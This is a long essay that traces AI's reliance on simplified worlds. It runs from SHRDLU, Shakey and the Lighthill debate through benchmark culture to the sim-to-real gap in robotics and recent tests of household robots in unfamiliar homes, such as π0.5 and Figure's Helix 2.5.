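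Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations in English about a simulated blocks world. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) argues that people draw on everything they know when they interpret a sentence, so it is a mistake to study grammar apart from meaning and reasoning. No programmer could supply everything a person knows, so he picked "a tiny bit of the world" and gave the program thorough knowledge of it.

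When the user typed "pick up a big red block", a green block was on top of the red one, so SHRDLU moved the green block to an empty space and then lifted the red one. It did this by breaking each goal into smaller ones. To grasp a block, it had to empty its hand, and to empty its hand, it had to find a free spot on the table. It kept a record of these goals, so it could explain any action by naming the larger goal it served. After the user had asked "why did you do that?" several times, it reached the original request and answered "because you asked me to".

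SHRDLU also used the scene to resolve ambiguous grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a blue pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is in the box. SHRDLU tried the first reading, found no such pyramid in its list of facts, and switched to the second. It could learn new words too. After the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could report that there were none on the table and build one.

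The blocks world lacked many of the difficulties that such a job presents elsewhere. SHRDLU had no camera and worked from a list of symbolic facts, such as that object B1 was a block, was red, stood at certain coordinates and supported object B2. The list was complete and correct on these points, nobody else moved anything, and the simulated hand never dropped a block. Winograd's simulation removed all of these difficulties, only some of which disappear when a laboratory clears a table for a robot arm.

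Some of the program's knowledge was also very limited. The user could tell SHRDLU that they owned the blue pyramid and every block that was not red, but nothing that supported a pyramid. SHRDLU then correctly deduced that the user did not own the box, which had a pyramid in it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out in 1977 that the program could identify which objects were owned without understanding what ownership is. It had no information about buying, for example.

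Winograd was frank about SHRDLU's limits. If someone says they dropped a bottle of Coke on a table and "it broke", most listeners assume that the bottle broke. If the speaker has just asked where the tool box is, they assume that the table broke, because people don't use tools to mend bottles. SHRDLU had only rough rules for choosing between such readings. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, and that nobody had tried to make the program good enough to hand to another user. The dialogue shows that the program's parts could work together, but it is weak evidence of how well SHRDLU would have worked for a new user, even one who talked only about blocks.

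### Shakey's rooms

Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had to deal with physical objects. According to Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), the project ran from 1966 to 1972 and produced a robot that could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects. In *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, a report to NASA, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe its surroundings as "a real laboratory environment". The researchers had prepared this laboratory with care, as the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *Intelligence without Reason* (1991). The walls were a single colour under careful lighting, and dark skirting boards marked where they met the pale floor. The objects were large blocks and wedges with a different matt paint on each face, which made their edges easy for the camera to find.

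Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described each action with three lists: what had to be true beforehand, what became true, and what stopped being true. To push a box into the next room, the robot had to be beside the box in the first room. Afterwards, the box was in the second room and no longer in the first. The planner assumed that everything not on the lists stayed the same, which is reasonable in a closed laboratory but not in a stockroom where staff move boxes all day.

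The SRI team tested a mild version of this problem. In a 1972 film, a man moves a box while Shakey is carrying out a plan. A monitoring program then checks which facts still hold and resumes the plan at a suitable step. Press coverage was less measured. Life magazine called the robot the "first electronic person" in 1970, according to SRI's *Shakey the Robot* page.

### The case for micro-worlds

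Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the laboratory where Winograd worked, defended this approach in a funding request to the US Department of Defense, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). They called each simplified model a micro-world and conceded that it was a "fairyland", since almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They considered it useful anyway because people think this way all the time.

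Their example is an engineer analysing a machine, who first assumes that there is no friction and that every part is perfectly rigid. The equations then give an absurd answer, an infinite resistance to disturbance at one frequency. The engineer takes this as a sign that the real machine has a resonance near that frequency, rather than as a reason to discard the model. A second model adds damping and gives two finite resonances close together. It is probably very inaccurate at other frequencies, but the engineer isn't using it there.

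Minsky and Papert wanted programs that could reason about everyday life. In the fable of the fox and the crow, the fox praises the crow's voice so that it will sing and drop its meat. A program that takes every statement literally will conclude that the fox admires the crow's singing. To understand the story, it needs a small theory of flattery that covers when to expect it, what forms it takes and what it leads to. It would need similar theories of bargaining, owning, eating and much else. Minsky and Papert were convinced that a powerful intelligence could cope with the real world using the equivalent of less than a million statements.

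They wrote that AI was already good by human standards at puzzles and games, but that it hardly approached a small child's ability in anything involving time, space or people's desires. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* had separate headings for vision in the blocks world and vision outside it.

The engineer's method is the one McMullin credited to Galileo. It works because the engineer knows what the first model left out and has equations for adding it back. The proposal's weak point is that nobody had comparable knowledge or equations for flattery or bargaining. Minsky and Papert knew about this gap, since they were requesting funding to fill it.

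### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to review the field, which he did in two months. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the research into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he labeled building robots. He found respectable if disappointing progress in the first two. He judged the bridge, which included chess programs and most work on toy worlds, a failure.

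Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program with $n$ options at each of $r$ steps has $n^r$ possible sequences. With ten options, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10 billion of ten steps. Faster computers hardly help, because a machine a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Lighthill concluded that general methods fail on large problems, and that programs succeed only when programmers build in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject.

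Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis and devoted a postscript to it, but he did not change his verdict. He wrote that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been "just sufficient" for a slow conversation about a table top. He expected combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider subject.

The Council printed four replies beside the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and dealt with it using heuristics, rules of thumb that rule out most options without guaranteeing a solution. Nobody could yet know whether heuristics would be enough for very large bodies of knowledge, so he called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith". Sutherland also gave a reason for building robots, one that Lighthill had missed. People who prepare a program's input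 by hand do a lot of the processing themselves without noticing. Researchers had not realised how messy images of the physical world are until they tried to make machines interpret them.

Donald Michie, who led robot research at Edinburgh, compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. The theoretical psychologist Christopher Longuet-Higgins largely accepted Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology, but thought AI's main value was setting a new standard of precision for theories of human thought.

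The computer scientist Roger Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill. He nevertheless pointed to one general principle about heuristics that researchers had already found, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, who all worked on Shakey. It concerns A\*, a method for finding the shortest route. A\* always extends the partial route with the lowest value of:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

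Here $g(n)$ is the length of the route so far to point $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route that A\* selects is a shortest one. The straight-line distance meets this condition because no route can be shorter.

A\* can greatly reduce the amount of searching. Suppose a robot on an empty grid can move one square north, south, east or west at a time, and its target is ten squares to the east. A search that spreads out evenly has to examine all 181 squares within nine moves of the start before it reaches the target. A\* with the straight-line estimate examines only 11, because every step in another direction raises $f$. In a maze the reduction may be much smaller, since the straight line is then a poor guide. The theorem shows that knowledge can limit the explosion, but it doesn't show how much knowledge a given problem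 needs.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, also replied to Lighthill, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing, with a failure rate below one in ten million, as a success for conventional engineering in a period when AI had disappointed. McCarthy answered that the system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. He said that landing without radio on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would require AI. In Cartwright's terms, the airport shields the landing system from such conditions.

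However, McCarthy also complained that AI suffered from a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the result without explaining which mechanisms made it work. This seems a stronger objection to toy worlds than the arithmetic of $n^r$. A toy problem is useful for what researchers learn by solving it, and a paper that reports only the success leaves that out.

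### Dreyfus on why micro-worlds don't add up

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different objection, most fully in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that joining many micro-worlds together would not produce the everyday world. A physicist can study part of a system alone and then add the rest, because the part obeys the same laws when it is connected, but Dreyfus denied that everyday life divides up like this. The worlds of business and the theatre are specialised parts of a life that people already share, and nobody can understand them without understanding much of the rest. The blocks world, he argued, is a set of facts cut off from the purposes and practices that give words such as "own" their meaning, rather than a small piece of that life.

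In an example from the 1970 proposal, Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. Minsky and Papert say that a program needs a theory of bargaining to infer that she wants the ball. In Dreyfus's view, the program must also know when that theory applies. Janet might be joking or trying to be kind, and telling these apart takes further knowledge, which itself applies only in some situations. Minsky and Papert had acknowledged that the list of things to know seems endless, but they insisted that it "is only large."

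No argument available in the 1970s could settle this. Dreyfus gave good reasons to doubt that anyone could write the list out, but these are not reasons to think a machine could never acquire the same knowledge another way.

### Brooks and robots in ordinary rooms

Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that researchers were doing the hard part of the work themselves by deciding which details mattered. A typical program received a few facts about a chair, such as that a person can sit or stand on it, and could then work out how to reach a hanging banana by a short search. A photograph of a real chair also shows its colour, its cushion and the room around it, but the researcher had already left out such details by writing down only the useful facts. Sutherland's 1972 defence of robots had started from the same worry.

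Brooks proposed building complete robots that sensed and acted in ordinary rooms with people walking about. His team added abilities in layers and tested each layer in those surroundings before starting the next. The lowest layer made a robot avoid obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Each layer linked sensing to action without a central model of the world.

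This worked well for simple behaviour. One of the group's robots, Herbert, could find drink cans in the laboratory's offices and pick them up, and the six-legged Genghis could walk over rough ground. In 1990 Brooks co-founded iRobot, which has sold tens of millions of Roomba vacuum cleaners since 2002. People run them in homes that no engineer has prepared. The approach succeeded first in an unusually forgiving job, since a missed patch of floor does little harm and the robot can pass over it again.

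Brooks's behaviour-based robotics stalled on tasks that require thinking about things out of sight. David Kirsh predicted this in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), arguing that reacting is enough when the surroundings show what to do next, but that much human activity depends on concepts and planning. Brooks himself had left open how many layers a robot could have before their interactions became too complex. His humanoid project, Cog, began in 1993 and ended about a decade later without coming close to general human abilities. From 2015 iRobot also sold Roombas that use a camera to build a map of the home, the kind of internal model Brooks had originally tried to do without.

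### What followed

Research in toy worlds produced methods that people still use. Route-finding software and video games use A\* and its descendants, and PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, describes actions much as STRIPS did. A\* and STRIPS both came from the Shakey project, where the painted blocks let researchers work on planning without first solving vision. Lighthill underestimated this kind of practical benefit, although he acknowledged that the research had produced useful programming languages.

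His forecasts about particular tasks had mixed success. He accepted that no general system able to handle a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did. But he thought recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s neural networks were reading a substantial share of American bank cheques.

Computer chess did not develop as either side had expected. Lighthill had recommended chess as a test of AI's prospects and found the best programs no better than county club players. McCarthy expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise patterns and "chess ideas", not just better search. He also lost a £250 bet on progress by 1978. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second, guided by a hand-tuned scoring rule.

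In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argues that building researchers' own understanding of a subject into a program helps for a while and then holds progress back. General methods that can exploit more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake this approach. His first example is chess, and he finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

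Work on language followed the same pattern. The closest thing to Minsky and Papert's plan was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down by hand. It eventually held more than 20 million statements, far above Minsky and Papert's estimate, but still did not give computers general common sense. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned instead by predicting the next word or part of a word in a training run of about 300 billion such pieces, and nobody gave it a theory of flattery. GPT-3's successors routinely answer questions like the ones about the fox's motives and Janet's offer.

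None of the people in the earlier arguments had proposed this. Minsky and Papert had written that "statistics unaided can do no good" unless someone attached them to a model of the situation. Lighthill expected AI to break up into specialised applications, and Brooks wanted to start with robots that move around. Dreyfus was right that nobody would finish writing the list. But he also thought that a machine would need something like a human body and human needs to share people's sense of what matters. Language models have got much further without either than his argument suggested. A defender could fairly reply that the models learned from text by people who do have bodies, but Dreyfus's prediction was about what the machine itself would need.

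Sutton's essay is short and uses examples chosen with hindsight, so it can't show how often large-scale learning fails. Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. For example, people designed the networks that recognise an object wherever it appears in an image and assembled the training data. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that language models were a clear example of the lesson, because they take in so much human knowledge from text.

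Both reservations seem right, and they fit Brooks's older argument about abstraction. Someone who writes that a chair is in the way has already decided which details of the room matter. A model trained on text starts with billions of such decisions already made, but a robot has to make them from camera images. Still, the record gives little support to the original hope of extending toy worlds piece by piece, since the language programs that worked outside toy worlds had learned from material produced outside them.

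### Why shared tasks persist

Researchers kept using simplified settings after the blocks world went out of fashion, partly for social reasons. Mark Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) recounts that US government funding for speech recognition and machine translation dried up after scathing criticism in the late 1960s. When the Defense Department's research agency returned to the field in the mid-1980s, its manager Charles Wayne required every team to work on the same data and had a neutral government body score the results with a measure agreed in advance. Funders could then see progress without trusting anyone's demonstration.

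David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), describes the common task framework, which needs public training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data. The framework suits researchers because a small team can download the data instead of building a robot, compare its method with a rival's in an afternoon, and give reviewers a number they can check.

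A score does not solve the problem McCarthy complained of, though. He had already objected that a newsletter printed the results of computer chess tournaments as if the programs were human players whose inner workings nobody could examine. In 1997 he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if researchers had spent their time breeding racing fruit flies, which would have taught them some science but mainly given them very fast flies.

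In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how much machine-learning research relies on the same datasets. They used records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the datasets they used. Between 2015 and 2020, research on most tasks became more concentrated on a few datasets, many of which had been made for other tasks. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses. These records cover only part of the field, and researchers need some concentration to compare results. But concentration also gives a handful of organisations a strong influence over which simplifications everyone else works with.

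New benchmarks have not solved this. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues traced 3,765 vision and language benchmarks in *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Many were never widely used, and scores on a large share of the benchmarks soon approached the maximum.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to what people claim for popular benchmarks. Their title, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, refers to a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. He finds rooms of oddly chosen objects, and finally a door marked "everything else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language resemble the museum. Each is a limited collection that somebody put together for particular reasons, yet researchers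 treat high scores as progress towards general vision or language understanding. They would keep benchmarks but tie each one to a specific task, and add other methods such as audits and close analysis of errors.

Researchers have incentives not to follow that advice. Anyone who builds a more realistic test has to pay for it, has no earlier scores to beat, and may have trouble persuading reviewers that 60% is a good result, whereas a one-point gain on a familiar dataset needs no explanation.

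## Robot experiments in simulators, laboratories and unfamiliar homes

Shared datasets are less useful in robotics than in vision or language research, because what a robot sees next depends on what it has just done. Robotics' nearest equivalent is a simulator, a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys why robotics researchers rely so heavily on simulators. A modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once. Even at normal speed, 4,000 simulated arms complete more than five months of continuous practice in an hour. Much of this practice is reinforcement learning, in which a robot fails constantly at first. A simulated arm can drop a bottle thousands of times without anyone having to clean up, and the simulator can return every object to its exact starting position.

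Every simulator simplifies the physical world. Roboticists use the term reality gap for the differences between the two that make a robot trained in simulation perform worse on real hardware. Training can make the problem worse, since a policy may learn behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

Aljalbout and colleagues separate this from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected score $J$ in simulation and in reality:

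$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

A simulator with the wrong floor colour differs from reality, but this doesn't affect the robot's performance if the policy $\pi$ ignores the floor. Engineers mainly care about the gap between performance in simulation and in reality, and they can often shrink it without making the simulator more accurate.

### Friction, motors, sensors and appearance

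Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and surfaces switch between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, simulators usually assume that objects are rigid, touch at a few points and obey a simple friction rule.

Small errors in that rule can make a grasp fail. Suppose an arm has to lift a half-kilogram can, which weighs 4.9 newtons, by squeezing it from both sides. Two fingers that each press with force $N$ can hold up a weight of $2\mu N$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, pressing with 5 newtons is just enough. A policy penalized for wasted effort will learn to press about that hard. If the real can is slightly more slippery, with $\mu$ at 0.4, the same squeeze supports only 4 newtons and the can falls.

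Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force immediately. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and a weak battery reduces the force they can produce. An arm that moves at half a metre per second and reacts 40 milliseconds late travels 2 centimetres too far, which is enough to knock over a can. Manufacturers often restrict access to the motor-control software, so researchers can't simply copy it into the simulator.

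Real sensor errors are also more complicated than those in most simulators. A typical simulator adds random noise of a fixed size to each measurement. Real depth cameras become less accurate with distance and lose data around the edges of objects, where a gripper often needs to go. Colour images also contain reflections, lens flare and surface textures that are hard to simulate realistically. Many teams therefore give the robot depth measurements instead, which don't include colour or gloss.

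Researchers can check whether a simulator is good enough for choosing between policies by correlating simulated scores with real ones. Suppose three policies score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation but 60%, 50% and 40% on a real arm. Each simulated score is 30 points too high, but the correlation is perfect and the best policy in simulation is also the best on the real arm. Another simulator might give 70%, 71% and 72% to policies that score 72%, 70% and 71% on the real arm. No simulated score is off by more than two points, but the correlation is −0.5 and the policy that came last in simulation is the best on the real arm.

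### How engineers deal with the gap

One remedy is to measure the real system, which engineers call system identification. They record a real arm carrying out a series of commands, replay the same commands in the simulator and compare the results. The offline replay error is the average squared difference between the simulated and real states, $s_t$, over $T$ time steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\rVert^2$$

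They then adjust the simulated friction, masses and delays to minimize this error, retrain the policy and test it on the arm again. In the can example, they would find that $\mu$ is 0.4, and the policy would learn to press with just over 6.1 newtons.

This works when the simulator has the right kind of model but the wrong numbers. If the simulator treats a sponge as rigid, no friction value will make it compress. Researchers can instead train a neural network to predict the simulator's remaining errors and correct them. Aljalbout and colleagues cite teams that did this for the aerodynamic forces on fast quadcopters and for a soft robot arm powered by compressed air.

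Domain randomisation avoids the need for exact measurements. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, and the simulator draws new values for every practice attempt. Training looks for the policy with the best average score across all these draws:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of drawn values, such as a friction coefficient and a motor delay, and $p(\xi)$ is the distribution they come from. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7, a squeeze of 8.2 newtons holds the can every time, including the real can at 0.4. But the arm now squeezes harder than it needs to, which matters if the next item is a paper cup. A can wet with condensation would still slip, because its $\mu$ of 0.2 is below the range.

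A policy that adapts during the task can avoid some of this compromise. In rapid motor adaptation, the policy first trains with information available only in the simulator, such as the exact friction. A second network then learns to estimate the effect of conditions like friction from the robot's recent movements, and the real robot uses these estimates. An arm trained this way could tighten its grip when a can starts to slip, instead of squeezing every can as hard as the most slippery one requires.

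Engineers can also build the simulation from a real scene. They film a room, reconstruct its shapes in three dimensions and use a neural network to draw the room from new viewpoints. The robot then practises in this copy. Someone still has to add the physical properties, because a video shows where a drawer is but not how heavy it is or whether it sticks. If nobody opens the drawer during filming, the software may not detect that it can open.

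Co-training means training on simulated and real data together. The simulated examples provide variety, and the real ones reveal the simulator's errors. The engineer has to decide how much weight to give each kind, the same choice that Ben-David and colleagues analysed for classifiers. Some methods also give less weight to simulated examples that are inconsistent with the physics in the real recordings.

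These remedies work well together, and engineers can make them easier to apply by choosing suitable hardware or having the robot move slowly. Delays and errors in the motor model matter less at low speed, but a shop that bought the robot to save time may lose much of that saving.

### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Four-legged robots trained in simulation have walked over rough ground, and drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing. Robot arms trained in simulation can rearrange objects on a table and assemble parts, but tasks with a lot of contact remain difficult.

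One reason is that a walking robot mostly needs an accurate model of itself, and its builders can measure its legs and motors once. An arm in a stockroom also has to cope with the weight, shape and surface of every product. A walking robot can often manage without cameras by sensing its joint positions and tilt, in which case the simulated ground doesn't need to look realistic.

Small errors also matter less in walking than in handling objects. A foot touches the ground briefly and the next step can usually correct a small error, while fingers have to keep hold of an object, and a small error in force can make them drop or crush it. Racing drones avoid contact altogether, but they need good models of airflow and motor response.

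Some developers of humanoid robots now train different skills on different kinds of data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance and movement controller that learned from over 1,000 hours of human motion data and from reinforcement learning in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. For household tasks such as unloading a dishwasher, Figure relied on data from the places where the robot would work.

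### OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand, presented in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), is the best-known attempt to train fine hand movements in simulation. The five-fingered hand, fixed in place with its palm up, held a cube and turned its faces. OpenAI had trained it entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

The team randomised the cube's size and weight, friction, gravity and the behaviour of the motors. For the network that located the cube in camera images, the team also varied the lighting, colours and camera positions. Training began with a single set of values, and the program widened a range whenever the policy performed well at its edge, so nobody had to choose the final ranges by hand. Aljalbout and colleagues describe this automatic method as one of several attempts to improve on ranges that people choose.

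OpenAI tested each version of the policy in ten attempts on the real hand. The best version succeeded in 60% of attempts when the solution needed 15 face rotations and 20% when it needed 26, the number for the hardest scrambles. With only ten attempts, the 20% result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. A policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged about two moves before failing, compared with about 27 for the best version, but the best version had also trained for much longer.

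The robot hand had a lot of help in the laboratory. An ordinary solving algorithm chose the moves, so the policy only had to learn how to carry them out. Cameras in a frame around the hand tracked the cube, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and sensors inside the cube measured the angle of each face. When the system used the cameras to measure those angles too, its success rate fell to 20% on the easier scrambles and zero on the hardest. Someone also had to put the cube back in the hand after each drop.

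The hand could still make progress in some conditions that were absent from its training, such as when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. This seems to be good evidence that randomisation teaches a robot to adapt, but the cameras and sensors stayed in place during those tests.

OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba cited a shortage of data as a reason. Later companies have tried to solve this by recording much more activity in the physical world.

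### New kitchens and bedrooms

*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, argues that robots have less trouble with agility than with doing even simple tasks correctly in a new place or with new objects. The company trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots with arms in 104 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as other types of robot and labelled images from the web.

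The model first writes a short instruction for itself, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the arm movements to carry it out. The company tested it in mock rooms and in three real homes, none of them in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. It received partial credit for each stage it completed.

To find out how varied the training data needed to be, the company trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 homes. Performance generally improved with more homes. With all 104, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test rooms themselves. This is strong evidence that, for these tasks, the unfamiliarity of a room was largely no longer a problem. Both versions still made mistakes, so most of the remaining errors probably came from the tasks themselves.

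Removing the data from the other types of robot made the model clearly worse at the household tasks, even though many of those robots were fixed to tables. Removing the web data made little difference to the average score on these tasks, but it made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a successor that also learns from failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. A model that imitates such a mixture tends to average good and bad behaviour, so Physical Intelligence labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The operator can then ask for fast, high-quality work. A second model can also generate an image of what the robot's cameras should see once the next step is finished, which helps when an instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle.

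Without extra training for each task, π0.7 could fold laundry, take out a rubbish bag and peel vegetables. It matched more specialised models at using an espresso machine, and it followed varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded a T-shirt using a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, matching expert human operators who controlled the same robot remotely and were attempting the task for the first time. A person folding by hand would be a much harder standard to match.

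The robot sometimes needed help with new appliances. A person coached it through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. Ai and colleagues then used the recorded coaching to train the part of the system that issues instructions, after which the robot could do the job alone. For a household, talking a robot through a task once would be far easier than recording hundreds of demonstrations, but someone still has to know how to coach it.

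### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, ran a larger test in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), called work in unseen places robotics' "holy grail" and announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds.

Figure had trained the robot on all three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. According to a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), the company collected no data in the test homes. It obtained the toys, towels and bedding separately, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none had appeared in the training data for the tasks. The robot used the beds, sofas and work surfaces already in each home. Staff scattered the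 toys and crumpled the towels instead of placing them in fixed positions. For each task, Figure used the same version of the model throughout.

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure. Attempts also had time limits, including one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

The experiment compared two versions of the robot's software, one first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, and the other started from random settings. Both then received the same training on the three tasks. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report. None of the three tasks made up more than 1.9% of the Index data.

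| Task | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All tasks | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

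Figure reports an overall rate of 9% without Index in its text, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. Either way, the improvement is far too large to be chance. Attempts in the same home are not fully independent, because a narrow bedroom or slippery table affects all of them, but the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes.

Figure counts a trial as a success only if the robot finishes the whole job, so its scores look low compared with those from tests that give partial credit. A robot that puts away 13 of 14 toys scores 93% with partial credit and zero under Figure's rule. If each toy were an independent step, a success rate of 40% on 14 toys would mean about 94% per toy, and the 62% for towels would mean about 89% per towel. Results for π0.5 and Helix 2.5 are therefore hard to compare, even though both systems tidied up in unfamiliar homes.

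The control shows that pretraining on Index helps a great deal compared with no pretraining. Figure did not use the 30 homes to test versions pretrained on the same amount of robot data or versions that started from a model trained on images and text, so the results don't show whether human recordings are better than either alternative. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its predecessor, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, but this comparison is weaker because the two models also began their training differently.

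Figure's videos show some recovery from errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the robot missing a toy, changing its angle and trying again. The same footage shows a person handing the robot the basket, and the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

### Is more data enough?

Many robotics companies now believe that enough varied data will close the remaining gap. Figure's *Introducing Index* calls generalisation "a data problem" and reports that contributors were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or almost five years of human work a day. *RDT2* reports collecting over 10,000 hours of demonstrations from people using a hand-held device, which allowed them to record in many places without taking a robot there.

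There is some evidence that training on varied data helps a model learn from other data. Physical Intelligence found that its models learned better from recordings of people as their robot training data grew larger and more diverse. A model trained on little robot data represents human and robot movements quite differently, but with more robot data the two representations overlap, and skills shown only by people start to transfer to the robot.

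Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of data and performance. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, another Chinese report, says that the company trained four models on nested parts of Index, the largest part eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action. Using the models trained on the three smaller parts, Figure predicted the error of the fourth to within 0.54% of the total change.

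This prediction was accurate, but it covers only one further doubling, and it concerns the error in predicting actions rather than the success rate. A small reduction in error might produce many more tidy rooms or hardly any. Figure would have to test all four models in the homes to find out. Figure also acknowledges in its write-up that Helix 2.5 does not solve the general problem of humanoid robots.

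极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two competitors quickly criticised the result. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, argued that a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time, so a 44% failure rate proved that Figure's approach does not generalise. That definition seems too strict, because the rise in success rate from 8% to 56% in homes the robot had never entered shows that something useful carried over, even if it wasn't enough.

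Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. If Helix 2.5 did each of the three chores once a day at these success rates, and the outcomes were independent, it would finish all three only about one day in six. Someone would have to check on it on the other days. Epoch AI, a research group that surveyed working robots, likewise assesses reliability separately from transfer to new environments.

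Zhao's company reported that its robot folded 778 of 785 items of clothing, or 99.1%. At that rate, it would fold four items in a row about 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's four towels. This doesn't show which system is better, because the robots folded different things under different rules, and Figure's also had to put each towel in the basket.

Rodney Brooks, who had argued decades earlier for testing robots in ordinary rooms, objects in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that data from videos of people's hands leaves out most of what the hands are doing. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and slipping. He describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, despite being able to see it clearly.

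Brooks also challenges the comparison with speech and image recognition. Those systems learned from huge datasets, but engineers had already spent decades learning to capture and prepare sound and pictures. He thinks touch has no comparable tradition. On this view, collecting a hundred times more video would mostly add information that robots already have.

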